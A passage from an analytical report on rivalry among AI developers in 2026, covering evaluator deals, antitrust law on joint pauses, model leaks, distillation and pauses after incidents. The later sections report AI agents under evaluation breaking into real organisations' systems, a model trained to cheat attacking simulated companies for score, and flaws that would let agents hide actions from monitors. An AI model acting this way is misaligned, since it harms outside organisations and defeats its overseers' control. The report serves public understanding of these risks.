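The terms had been in dispute until shortly before the announcement. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic responded that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. Both companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals.

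OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developers, and METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce is checking OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire is analysing models while they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

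In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thinks its agreements with them fall short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord that six companies signed in September, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports his view, describing a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with access limited to what the project needs. A time-limited project with a defined question can be very useful, but Altman had said he would match Amodei's proposal, which was for ongoing access. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

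In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's researchers had seen test scores of unreleased models and interviewed staff, under an arrangement that Anthropic says was separate from the embedded evaluators. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot", partly because the causes of the acceleration could give rivals a "roadmap". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

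Evaluators might one day supply the information that competitor clauses require. An organisation that works inside two companies could say which has the weaker safeguards without revealing how either company's safeguards work. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, though the companies have discussed banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Evaluators can't remove the scientific uncertainty, however. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it is very hard to know whether test results mean much outside the test settings.

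### What antitrust law permits

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This reverses a competitor clause by making more caution depend on rivals' caution, and it is much harder to carry out legally.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why an agreement between AI developers to pause could be illegal in the US. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output.

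The legal risk depends on how tightly the companies bind themselves. Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal agreement to pause carries the greatest risk, because the provisions that would make it work, such as notification, verification and penalties, would also be the best evidence against the companies in court.

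Safety may not be an accepted defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the purpose of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

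A developer that weakens its safeguards in response to a rival acts alone, so on Felstead's account of the law it would have made no agreement, but two developers that promise each other to keep their safeguards high may have made one. It is therefore legally easier to match a rival's weaker safeguards than to agree not to. The embedded-evaluator pledges probably avoid this problem, since each company made its own pledge and neither has to stop selling anything if the other fails an assessment.

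Governments could reduce the legal risk of cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests using that guidance to clarify when a court would weigh the benefits of a safety pause. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds, because complying with it would not be a conspiracy. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to help build the tools for slowing development.

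In November, Amodei suggested that the law should make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Parekh contrasts this with the 14 days Anthropic itself waits without such a law. A longer wait would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage for as long as its rivals were free not to wait.

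## Leaks, distillation and refusing service to rivals

A developer that withholds a model can still lose control of it. Information about the model may leak, people may use it without permission, or competitors may train their own models on its answers.

Leaked information acts like an announcement the developer did not choose to make. Rivals learn what is possible, and investors and officials may react, but nobody gains the capability itself. People who gain unauthorised access to a model do get its capability, and the damage depends on what they obtained, because a developer can close a stolen account but can't take back stolen weights. Distillation does not require a breach, since a competitor can buy a model's answers and train its own model on them.

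### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, LLaMA did better than the much larger GPT-3 on every task in a set of 20. Meta described how it had trained the models but gave the weights only to people it approved. Its announcement, quoted by Vice, offered access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. The licence forbade commercial use, a restriction Meta said would help prevent misuse.

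A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to download the weights on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another, so Meta had no central copy to remove. People soon put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face as well. CyberScoop found that someone had asked to add the link to Meta's GitHub page.

Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted or linked to the weights. The requests could make the weights harder to find but could not delete them from private computers. The company did not deny the leak. In a statement reported by Boughedda, it acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process and said it would keep sharing models with researchers.

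Other developers quickly built on LLaMA. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, which they had made for less than $600 by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. They could have done this without the leak, because academics could get LLaMA from Meta. The leak mattered more to hobbyists and small companies, whom Meta would probably have turned down. Within days, programmers also got the smaller models running on ordinary laptops.

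The press reports of March 2023 documented copying of the model but no attacks. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta about the leak, mainly to warn that people might use the model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. The lack of documented harm is only weak evidence that little occurred, because Meta could not see how anyone used the leaked copies. A provider of hosted access would have had records to search.

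### Whether the leak changed Meta's policy

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially. Björkegren gives this sequence but does not claim that the leak caused the release.

The leak gave Meta two reasons to change how it released its models. It showed that a developer can't give weights to many researchers and expect all of them to keep the files private. Meta also saw outsiders improve its model for free, which is the benefit open developers hope for.

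The leak did not force Meta to publish Llama 2, a new model with new weights. Meta could have kept it on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. According to Meta's documentation, Llama 2's training began in January 2023, before the leak, so the leak cannot explain why Meta built the model. The leaked LLaMA's licence still forbade commercial use, so a law-abiding company could not build a product on it. Meta chose to remove that restriction for Llama 2, and its commercial interest in openness is enough to explain why.

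The leak therefore probably discredited sharing weights only with approved researchers, and left Meta to choose between offering hosted access and publishing the weights. Records of Meta's plans for Llama 2 before 3 March would show whether it had already chosen.

### The Mythos drafts

Anthropic accidentally leaked information, but not a model, on 26 March 2026, twelve days before it launched Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Anthropic's website management system made files public by default. Many of the files were discarded images, but they also included plans for a private meeting of European chief executives and a draft post about Mythos. Anthropic removed public access after Fortune, which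 published the story, told the company about the files.

According to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026), the draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities and set out a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained a new model, which it considered a "step change", and that a small group of customers was testing it. It blamed human error for the exposure and said the files did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the drafts allegedly appeared online the next day in two versions that differed only in the model's name.

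Within days, Anthropic had a second accident and leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). A competitor can learn from such code how the software around the model works, which is more useful to an engineer than a draft announcement. The leaked code does not contain the model's weights.

Investors reacted on 27 March by selling shares in cybersecurity companies. By mid-afternoon in London, CrowdStrike had fallen 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6% and Tenable 8.3% (ShareCompare, 2026). Analysts at two investment banks disagreed with the sellers. Berenberg pointed out that Claude could already find and repair flaws in code. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported that Stephens thought a model like Mythos might increase threats instead of reducing the need for security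 products.

The falls may have had little to do with danger. Quinn reported in *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling* that shares in CrowdStrike and Zscaler had also dropped on 23 February, without any leak, after Anthropic launched a tool that scans code for flaws. Investors seem to have feared Anthropic as a competitor to security firms, and the draft gave them another reason for that fear. Within two weeks, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Project Glasswing.

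Rival developers said little in public about the leak. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Glasswing began, but 19 days after the leak. The extra time to plan makes it somewhat more plausible that the release was a deliberate response.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group used that person's access and guessed where the model was hosted, based partly on information from an earlier breach at the AI training company Mercor.

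The evidence that the group had access is fairly good. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The evidence about what the group did with the model is weaker. Bloomberg's source said the group had used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

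Nobody has reported that the group obtained the model's weights, though some headlines called this a leak of the model. The group was using a hosted model, so Anthropic could end the access once it had traced it. Meta could not do this after the LLaMA leak. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the launch.

The incident suggests that developers should expect restricted programmes to leak quickly. In the earlier invented example, each of fifty members leaked access at a rate of 0.001 per year, so the chance of any leak in the first two weeks would be about 1 in 500. One incident can't establish the true rate, but the example was probably too optimistic, partly because it counted only members, not the developer's own suppliers.

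David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that if a chat group could get in, China already had. His fear is reasonable, but he offered no evidence for it. A spy would have more reason than a group of enthusiasts to keep their access secret.

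### Learning from a competitor's answers

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. DeepSeek made its six smaller versions of R1 this way.

Hosted access to a model helps competitors because its answers contain some of what the developer paid to teach it. The developer may have spent months finding out which methods solve a problem, while a competitor can get worked solutions for the price of a query. The competitor can also use the stronger model to write training tasks or grade its own model's answers. However, the competitor doesn't get the weights and still needs a capable model of its own to train.

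A developer can't easily prevent distillation without losing customers, because a request for training data may look the same as a request from an honest user. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

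Published experiments give conflicting results on how much a competitor can gain from distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge. Human raters liked their answers, but on tests of ability the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks the training data covered well.

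DeepSeek got much better results with R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company trained an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on R1's output, and it scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. A similar Qwen model that learned by trial and error, without R1's output, scored 47.0%. Reasoning seems to transfer much better when a model is trained on the intermediate steps. This may be why several American developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and why Anthropic's allegations focus on attempts to reconstruct it.

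### The allegations against Chinese developers

OpenAI first said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports OpenAI's claim that Chinese companies had reached its models through intermediaries and combined the output with other training methods. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

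The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* noted in February that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had explained its allegations in detail. Anthropic claimed that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

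Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Its most telling evidence is that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also try a new model, but would not usually move so much repetitive traffic so quickly.

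Later claims involved much larger numbers. In a 10 June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them. These figures cover different periods, so the table also gives daily averages.

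| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges claimed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 20,000 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
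| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. At least 122 million of the exchanges in the September figure were not in the June letter. Either the activity increased sharply after 5 June, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

Outsiders can't check these counts because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. The counts could be too low if Anthropic missed some accounts, or too high if it included requests from unrelated customers, which it says resellers mixed in to hide the distillation.

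On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The accusations support the developers' account, but the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from those same developers.

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed reported the February allegations, and Alibaba did not answer a June request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound". The Chinese government also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies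 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made a more substantial reply in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). He argued that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" behind it. The first point is true, but it does not rebut the charge that the companies used false accounts to break a contract. Computer Weekly adds that many people accuse American developers of training on other people's work without permission. This accusation weakens the developers' moral complaint but does not affect the evidence against the companies.

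### How much capability the Chinese models gained

No independent study has measured how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the US agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. EconoTimes points out that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify its role.

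The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much distillation helps a rival's model. Alpaca needed only 52,000 examples to learn to follow instructions, about a third of the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Millions of examples that show a model how to do something it can already do would add very little. The companies' willingness to pay is also weak evidence, because answers are cheap. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens (an invented length and price), the total would be $390,000, which a developer might spend on data of modest value.

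The developers also have an interest in a high estimate of how much distillation helps rivals. Anthropic supports US limits on chip exports to China, and DeepSeek's success with fewer chips had made those limits look ineffective. If that success came from copying American models, the limits look more effective. Anthropic argues that collecting and using answers at scale requires advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for export controls. But the US agencies say that distillation reduces the computing a developer needs. Both can be right, in which case export controls would slow distillation but distillation would still make the controls less effective.

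If distillation transfers dangerous capabilities, it can defeat the purpose of a restricted release. Anthropic says copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals, and a competitor has little reason to collect them. If the competitor then publishes the weights, anyone can use the model. Ruberry reports that Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in cyber abilities. The warning came less than six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

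This does not show that Z.ai copied Mythos. Competitors can distil only from a model they can access, and only selected partners were authorised to use Mythos Preview. Withholding the best model therefore gives some protection against distillation, because rivals have to learn from a weaker one. That protection shrinks whenever the developer starts selling a better model to the public.

A developer can also make its model's answers less useful for distillation. In October, Anthropic said that early results showed its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99% less data to collect, according to EconoTimes. Some honest customers had to change their software, and the safeguards could block some harmless requests, though fewer than 0.1%. The safeguards also don't prevent every form of distillation. Martindale notes that a competitor can buy records of other people's conversations with a model,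 which is harder to stop than direct collection.

Nobody has yet measured how much distillation contributed to the Chinese companies' progress, but the new safeguards may make that possible. If the safeguards work as well as Anthropic says, and distillation was central to that progress, the companies' next models should fall further behind. If the gap stays the same, distillation probably mattered less than the allegations imply, or the companies found another source.

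### Refusing to serve a competitor

A developer may decide that it is safer not to sell to a competitor at all. We can judge whether its reason is security or competition by asking what would change its mind. The developer should become willing to sell once the danger has passed if its concern is security, or once the customer is no longer a rival if its concern is competition.

Anthropic's dispute with Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant, is a clear example of a developer refusing service for competitive reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships.

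Windsurf let its users connect their own Claude accounts and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the business. Once Windsurf was no longer about to belong to OpenAI, Anthropic restored its access, although Claude was no safer than it had been a few weeks earlier.

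Anthropic had mixed motives for its rule on Chinese ownership. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by firms based in China or other countries it does not supply. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use distillation to compete with American developers. The security concern would apply even to a Chinese-owned bank that never trained a model. The concern about distillation is partly commercial. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Since few of the affected companies were AI developers, that loss is some evidence that the security concern was sincere.

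Customers excluded by Anthropic's ownership rule had alternatives. Zhipu offered Claude users a cheap way to switch to its own model, so the rule may have helped a rival find customers. If Anthropic's allegations are correct, several Chinese laboratories also kept using Claude through resellers. The rule is more likely to cut off a company that obeys it, such as the Singapore office of a Chinese retailer, than a laboratory willing to use thousands of false accounts.

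OpenAI's decision about Cursor, another coding assistant, resembles the Windsurf case. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also owns the developer of the Grok models. A coding assistant can record what programmers ask and which answers they keep, and both would be valuable to a competing developer. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to withdraw its models, and perhaps a reason to fear distillation, but SpaceX's ownership does not make the models more dangerous in Cursor than in any other coding tool.

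Cursor had more alternatives than Windsurf did, because it had offered its own coding model since 2025 and its new owner could supply Grok. Cursor's customers also had more warning than Windsurf's, because OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, which gave them 76 days to choose another model or tool.

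## How rivals respond when incidents reveal capabilities

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a then-unreleased model that OpenAI called "even more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

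Rivals learned that OpenAI had a stronger model in reserve. They also learned that agents could attack a real company during a test, which gave them a reason to check their own tests.

### Five possible responses

After an incident like this, a rival can tighten its own safeguards, delay its work, disclose similar events, carry on as before, or use the incident to win customers. In Commey's formula, a developer's objective is its profit minus the share of the harm it bears, and an incident can change each part. The rival may raise its estimate of the harm its own models could do, and it may expect courts, regulators or customers to make it bear more of that harm. It may also expect a larger profit from carrying on if the other company has paused or is losing customers.

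Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of training is worth $40 million to the rival. The rival expects the training to cause $100 million of harm on average, of which the rival would bear a tenth. A new safeguard would cost $15 million and prevent 90% of the harm. The table gives the rival's net gain from each choice, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Carry on | Carry on with the safeguard | Delay | Best choice |
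|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 30 | 24 | 0 | Carry on |
| The rival now expects 300 of harm | 10 | 22 | 0 | Add the safeguard |
| It also expects to bear a fifth of the harm | −20 | 19 | 0 | Add the safeguard |
| The same, but the safeguard is not ready | −20 | – | 0 | Delay |
| The same, and the month is now worth 70 | 10 | – | 0 | Carry on |

A rival that discovers a danger will usually prefer to fix its safeguards and keep working. It will stop mainly when it doesn't yet have a fix. Outside pressure makes stopping more likely, and competition makes it less likely.

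If a rival finds a similar incident in its own records, it has to decide whether to disclose it. If it doesn't, victims or outside testers may reveal the incident anyway, and the company will look as if it was hiding something. Disclosing second is easier than disclosing first, because people already know that such incidents happen and may think the first one was worse. Advertising itself as the safe alternative is riskier for the rival, because it will look worse than its competitor if someone later finds that it had the same problem.

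### What each company stopped

Pausing training delays future models. Pausing evaluation delays what a developer learns about its models, so it makes sense mainly when the tests are dangerous. Pausing a release costs the developer sales immediately, but its staff can keep using and improving the model. The table lists these types of pause separately, with the cause each company named.

| Date in 2026 | Company and response | What it affected | How long it lasted | Cause given |
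|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI stops research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Training and evaluation | Limited service returned "fairly quickly", the rest case by case | Its own incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic stops all cyber evaluations | Evaluation | Internal tests stopped briefly; external tests had resumed by 31 August | Its own incidents, found after OpenAI's disclosure |
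| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents | Disclosure only | – | A review prompted by OpenAI's incident |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Training | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August | Its own incidents |
| Summer | Meta discloses that its models reached real organisations during evaluations | Disclosure only | – | Its own incidents |
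| After the July incident | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training | Two weeks | Its own incident and Astra's abilities |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | Training | Longer than two weeks | Its own incident and Astra's abilities |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that falls short of new security rules | Training and evaluation | Until each activity met the rules | Astra's abilities |
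| 1 September | OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers | Release | No end date; wider access for defenders to follow | Astra's abilities |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Training and internal use | 11 days | Its own incident |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | No end date | Worse results in safety tests, according to press reports |
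| 30 September | Google limits Gemini 4 Argon to vetted organisations | Release | About two weeks for paying customers | Safety concerns |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model and pauses general release of new frontier models | Training and release | Training until January at least; release open-ended | No incident |

OpenAI's summer pauses were narrower than some reports implied. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote that the company had paused frontier training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company halted one stage of training for two weeks but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If OpenAI stopped preparing that run on the day it admitted responsibility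 for the break-in, the hold lasted 38 days.

OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in it, as reasons for slowing down. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its safety framework. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI therefore limited Astra's cyber functions mainly because of what the model could do, although it also applied lessons from the July incident to its safeguards.

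The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI gave up plans to launch the successor after it did worse in safety tests, according to *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. OpenAI released another flagship model in November, so it did not stop releasing models for long.

Anthropic's training pause resembled OpenAI's, but *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* describes it as apparently smaller. It covered only "higher-risk" environments (environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by 31 August. Some environments were still awaiting human review, and others an improved monitor. Anthropic did not say how much of its training the pause affected, so outsiders cannot compare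 the disruption with OpenAI's.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* covers Meta's disclosure and treats the incidents at all three companies as a sign of an industry-wide risk.

### Who carried on

Several competitors launched models while others had paused. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's admission, and Meta released Muse Glimmer in August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced a restricted release of Argon during the same pause. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout. In the first days of September it released Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

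The dates make it unlikely that these companies timed their launches to exploit a pause. OpenAI revealed its two-week August pause only on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. It announced the September pause on the 25th, three days after Opus 5.5 came out. Rivals may have heard something privately, but they would still have needed months to train and test a model. A pause is more likely to help a competitor that was already about to launch than to cause a launch.

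Anthropic initially said, on 14 August, that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios saw this as a reversal of Anthropic's and OpenAI's usual roles. But Anthropic was already pausing parts of its training by then, or did so soon afterwards, and on 31 August it argued for coordinated pacing across the industry. It therefore opposed a general pause of its own models, but not a slowdown under rules that would also bind its rivals.

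Others opposed a general slowdown more directly. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued after Amodei's November essay that rules written for the largest laboratories would let those laboratories shape the rules and keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his criticism and also says that Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when it released Gemini 4 Neon. Freedom Bunker is a weak source for that count because it reposts other people's articles and is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals. The launches show that Google kept releasing models, but not how much safety work it did at the same time.

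### Learning about a shared danger

Anthropic's review is the best evidence that one company learned from another's incident. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and said the admission prompted it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

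Without OpenAI's disclosure, these events might have stayed hidden for much longer. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of its test records. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. A company that has reported no incidents may therefore be safer than Anthropic, or it may not have checked its records for them.

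Anthropic also used the details OpenAI published. Although Claude had reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, Anthropic strengthened its test environments against deliberate escapes as well. It then trained an experimental model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating and placed it in simulations based partly on OpenAI's account. The model attacked simulated companies to get a higher score, while Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. This suggests that flawed training can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents at either company.

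Anthropic's August post lists two measures that began before the July break-in and so cannot be responses to it. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, after finding that it was producing them faster than it could check them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

Neither company solved the problem during the summer. OpenAI tightened its network controls in August, yet in September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, one of which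 agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Fear of regulation and bad publicity

The companies had other reasons to be seen acting carefully. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. AI company employees had also signed a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for government help with slowing development. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders had signed it. A company that ignored the letter would risk losing staff and public trust.

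US Rep. Lieu's office published an article that discussed an AI Kill Switch Act alongside OpenAI's new controls. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay to Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI asked California to extend its AI safety law, SB 53, to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI might have done this to avoid stricter rules, to make rivals bear costs it was already paying, or because it thought the rule was right.

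OpenAI announced its September training pause a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September, five days before the announcement. Bad publicity from the disclosure can therefore explain the timing of the announcement, but it can't have caused the pause unless OpenAI stopped only part of its training at first.

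Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations a week before it told the public why. Press coverage could not have forced that decision, although the company may have feared future coverage. Fear of exposure and concern about harm both give a company reason to stop a dangerous test at once, so we cannot tell from its quick action which mattered more.

The costs are somewhat more informative. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model use it monitored. A company interested only in its image could have chosen something cheaper, because outsiders can't see how thoroughly it monitors its own research. But a second break-in would have seriously harmed OpenAI, so even a company that cared only about its reputation might have paid for real protection.

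### Competitive opportunity

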